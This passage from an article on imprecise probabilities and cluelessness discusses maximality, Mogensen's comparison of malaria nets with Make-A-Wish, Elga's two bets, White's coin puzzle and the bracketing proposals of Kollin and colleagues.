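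His main argument for such beliefs is that they are less arbitrary. An agent's evidence and principles, such as fitting beliefs to the data and preferring simple hypotheses, narrow her probabilities only so far. To narrow them further, she has to favour some ways of weighing the considerations over others for no reason. Critics answer that the ends of the range are arbitrary too, and ask why it should stop at 8/9 and not at 0.9. DiGiovanni accepts that the boundaries are vague, but thinks that having to make some arbitrary choices doesn't justify making all of them arbitrarily. This reply is convincing when the threshold for action lies well inside the range. But if the range ended near 0.75, whether the agent may press would depend on exactly where she drew the boundary.

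Imprecise beliefs also let an agent act on reasons other than consequences. Suppose she promised the lever's owner not to touch it. With an exact probability of 0.77, she would have to break the promise or act against her estimate of the consequences. With a range of 1/2 to 8/9, that estimate favours neither option, so she can decide by her promise. Keeping it then doesn't reveal a hidden probability below 3/4, because she didn't choose by estimating consequences.

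### Two charities

Mogensen applies maximality to two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to critically ill children for an average of about $7,500 each. In 2013 it helped a boy who had finished leukaemia treatment spend a day as Batman's sidekick in San Francisco. The Against Malaria Foundation's bednets cost about $4.50 each, and GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the charity saved the life of a child under five for roughly $4,500.

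Saving a life is better than granting a wish, all else equal, but the nets also have uncertain effects on population, which is why Greaves treats them as a case of complex cluelessness. Mogensen adds that a larger population might strain the environment more or produce more inventions, and either could slightly change the risk of human extinction. On some estimates of how many people might live in the future, changing that risk by far less than a millionth of a percentage point would matter more than all the lives the nets save directly.

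The table adapts a simplified version of this choice by Kollin and colleagues.

| Who is affected | Value if the donor funds nets | Value if the donor funds wishes |
|---|---|---|
| Child at risk of malaria | 10 | 0 |
| Critically ill child | 0 | 1 |
| Future people, if resources run out | −100 | −100 |
| Future people, if resources last | 50 | 50 |

Suppose resources run out with probability 0.3 if the donor funds wishes, and with some probability between 0.2 and 0.8 if she funds nets. (The paper's range starts at 0.3, but with that range funding nets would never be better for future people than funding wishes.) The expected value of funding wishes is 1 − 30 + 35 = 6. The expected value of funding nets is between −60 and 30, and is higher than that of wishes only if the probability of running out is below 0.36. Under maximality, someone who cares only about the total may support either charity.

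Mogensen admits he can't prove that a rational donor's probabilities must be spread this widely, because nobody has a satisfactory theory of which priors belong in the set. He relies on the intuition that the evidence is too ambiguous to rule out either answer, and thinks the burden of proof falls on anyone who disagrees.

### Does maximality permit too much?

Many people would take Mogensen's result as a sign that something has gone wrong. If the remote effects of saving children are so unclear, maximality might even permit a donor to help malaria spread, as far as total consequences are concerned. DiGiovanni replies that this objection again judges beliefs by the behaviour they imply, which he calls motivated reasoning. A donor can still refuse to spread malaria because it would wrong the people who catch it. He adds that maximality gives sensible answers about everyday aims, since no reasonable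 prior implies that walking blindly into traffic is a good way to avoid injury.

This reply defends imprecise beliefs better than it defends maximality, which has a technical fault that Mogensen acknowledges. Suppose one bet pays 10 if the lever works, another pays 10 if it does harm, and a third option pays 4 for certain. If the probability that the lever works ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, the certain 4 is better than the first bet on some priors and better than the second on others. Maximality therefore permits taking the 4, even though at least one of the bets is worth 5 or more on every prior.

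A stricter rule permits only actions that are best under some prior in the set. It excludes the certain 4, but it also rules out a common and apparently reasonable kind of caution. In a problem from Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Maximality allows both choices, but no single prior supports them both, because the first requires red to be more probable than black and the second requires the reverse.

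Another rule compares the lowest expected value of each action. Under this rule, the agent should leave the lever alone, because the expected value of pressing it could be as low as −1, while that of refraining is always 0. Mogensen thinks rationality may permit such pessimism but surely doesn't require it. He knows of no rule better than maximality overall, and concludes only that we can't rule maximality out.

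### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that no rule for acting on imprecise beliefs is acceptable. He offers an agent two bets about rain, one after the other. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. She knows in advance that she will be offered both, she will learn nothing between them, and she cares only about money. If she accepts both, she gains $5 whether or not it rains.

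Suppose her probability of rain, *p*, ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. Bet A is worth 15 − 25*p*, which ranges from $12.50 down to −$5. Bet B is worth 25*p* − 10, which ranges from −$7.50 up to $10. Maximality lets her refuse each bet, but if she refuses both, she passes up a certain $5. An agent with an exact probability would never refuse both, because she would refuse A only if *p* were at least 0.6 and B only if *p* were at most 0.4.

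Elga then goes through the ways to avoid this result:

- The agent could bet according to the midpoint of her range, 0.45. She would then have to value a ticket that pays $100 if it rains at exactly $45. But if her evidence is too vague to support an exact probability, it seems too vague to support an exact price.
- Her range could narrow when she acts, so that refusing A leaves only probabilities of 0.6 or more. Then someone who put on a raincoat would have to become more confident of rain, although her choice of coat is no evidence about the weather.
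- She could refuse A while planning to accept B. When B arrives, though, it offers exactly the same gains and losses as it would have if nobody had mentioned A. Elga asks why someone who cares only about money should care about keeping her plan.

He makes much the same objection to calling the pair of refusals irrational while each refusal is rational by itself.

Elga later conceded, in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga 2012), that this argument fails against the pessimistic rule about lowest expected values. An agent who follows that rule foresees that if she accepts A, she will also accept B, for a certain $5, and that if she refuses A, she will also refuse B. She therefore accepts both. But the same rule sometimes requires her to pay to avoid relevant information.

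Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that an agent with imprecise beliefs can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also denies that Elga has made his case. An obvious reply to Elga is that the agent can compare whole plans before the first bet. Accepting both bets beats refusing both by $5 under every prior, so maximality rules out planning to refuse both. She must then be willing to stick to her plan. Elga finds a rule against breaking plans no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors, but the purpose of this plan is to secure the $5. His argument makes imprecise beliefs harder to act on, but it doesn't show which exact probability she should have had.

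### White's coin

White's puzzle concerns learning instead of betting. Suppose an agent knows almost nothing about some claim, so her probability for it runs from 0.1 to 0.9. A friend who knows whether the claim is true covers both faces of a fair coin and writes "true" on one and "false" on the other, putting the correct word on the heads side. She tosses the coin and it lands showing "true".

Before the toss, her probability of heads was exactly 1/2. Now she knows that the coin landed heads if and only if the claim is true, so heads and the claim must have the same probability. Seeing the word "true" is no evidence for the claim, because the toss was fair and the word was equally likely to come up whether or not the claim was true. Her probability for the claim therefore still runs from 0.1 to 0.9, and now so does her probability of heads. If she had seen "false", the range for heads would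 have been the same. She could therefore have predicted before the toss that looking at the coin would replace her exact probability of heads with a wide range.

Topey argues in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that this makes the standard account of imprecise beliefs inconsistent with the principle that people should now hold the beliefs they expect to hold later. Defenders of the account must either reject that principle or accept exact probabilities in White's case.

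The result looks less strange if we follow each prior separately. A prior that assigns the claim a probability of 0.9 assigns heads 0.9 after "true" and 0.1 after "false", which average to 1/2. The two values also average to 1/2 for every other prior in the set. The two ranges look identical only because they don't show which prior moved in which direction.

Looking still creates a practical problem. Before she looks, a bet that wins $1.20 on heads and loses $1 on tails has an expected value of 10 cents, and she prefers taking it to refusing. After she looks, its expected value ranges from −78 cents to 98 cents, and she no longer has a preference. She may therefore want to bet without looking, which is odd for someone who wants to make well-informed decisions.

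### Learning before acting

Gathering information can also resolve her indecision. Suppose she can open the lever's case and find out for certain whether the fourth press would work, but doing so lowers her payoff by 0.1. If she looks first and presses only if it is safe, her expected value is *p* − 0.1, which ranges from 0.4 to about 0.79. This is better than refraining under every prior in the set, and better by at least 0.23 than pressing without looking, which is worth 4*p* − 3. Under maximality she should therefore look first, although the rule didn't settle whether she should press or refrain.

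Defenders of ordinary altruistic work can use this to argue against despair. Even if nobody can say whether a particular project helps, doing research or saving money until better evidence comes in might be clearly good.

How much this helps depends on how much she can learn. Suppose the inspection is free but gives the right answer only 60% of the time. Pressing only if the result is good is then worth 1.8*p* − 1.2, which runs from −0.3 to 0.4, so it is no longer clearly better than refraining. For it to be clearly better, the inspection would have to be right more than 75% of the time. Research into remote effects may never be that reliable, and it has remote effects of its own. For example, DiGiovanni mentions findings that inspire people to support a worse policy, and someone who saves money has to trust whoever eventually spends it.

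### Setting aside what nobody can judge

Most people who compare the two charities want to leave out the distant effects and fund the nets. Kollin and colleagues try to turn this intuition into a theory, which they call bracketing. They propose two versions:

- In bottom-up bracketing, the agent sets aside each beneficiary for whom neither option is clearly at least as good, then adds up the effects on everyone else.
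- In top-down bracketing, she looks for the largest groups of beneficiaries for whom the total comparison is clear. She prefers an option if it is at least as good for all these groups and better for at least one.

In the table, both versions set aside future people. The nets are worth 10 to the remaining beneficiaries and the wishes are worth 1, so she should fund the nets. More generally, the paper argues that bracketing favours helping people in the near term over trying to shape the far future.

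Bottom-up bracketing can go badly wrong. Suppose option A gives Ann 1 and gives 10 to either Bob or Carl, depending on an event whose probability could be anything. Option B gives Ann nothing and gives 20 to whichever of Bob and Carl would get nothing from A. Whatever happens, B produces a total of 20 and A produces 11. But the agent can't tell which option is better for Bob or which is better for Carl, so bottom-up bracketing ignores both and chooses A because it is better for Ann. The authors prefer the top-down version because it considers all three people together and chooses B.

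Both versions can produce circular rankings of the options. In this example, option Y gives the second person a gamble whose expected value could be anywhere from 0 to 20.

| Option | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 10 |
| Y | 1 | 0 to 20 |
| Z | 2 | 5 |

The agent sets aside the second person when she compares X with Y, and prefers Y. She does the same when she compares Y with Z, and prefers Z. When she compares Z with X, everything is clear, and X is better by 10 to 7. If she paid a little for each exchange, she could end up with X again and less money. Kollin and colleagues respond with a rule that permits all three options when they are available together. They also extend bracketing to sequences of choices in a way that they argue prevents such losses.

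The philosopher Brian Hedden has a more basic objection to principles of this kind. He argues that when neither option is clearly better for one person, the reasons concerning that person don't balance exactly, so a small benefit to somebody else needn't settle which option to choose. Kollin and colleagues reply that the objection assumes a view of how reasons combine that bracketing rejects. On their bottom-up version, a person for whom the comparison is unclear provides no reason either way.

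That answer is consistent, but Hedden's objection has force because insensitivity to small improvements was part of the case for imprecise beliefs. Suppose pressing the lever gives a bystander a guaranteed benefit of 0.1, while the gain of 1 or loss of 3 goes to someone a century later. Under bracketing, the agent should press for the bystander's sake. If the extra 0.1 went to the later person instead, it would not settle whether to press, just as raising the reward to 1.1 did not.

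Bracketing may also remove an agent's reason to investigate the effects it ignores. A commenter on *Bracketing cluelessness*, a forum post about the theory, pointed out that an agent can end up ignoring both those effects and the value of learning about them.

The verdicts also depend on what counts as a beneficiary. Kollin and colleagues allow beneficiaries to be people, short episodes in people's lives, or regions of space and time. If one region contains both the bystander and the later victim, the agent can't separate the certain benefit from the uncertain harm, and bracketing no longer implies that she should press. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) develops a version centred on people. But even a short delay can change who is born, so an agent who treats people as the beneficiaries needs a way to compare a future in which somebody exists with one in which that person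 never does.
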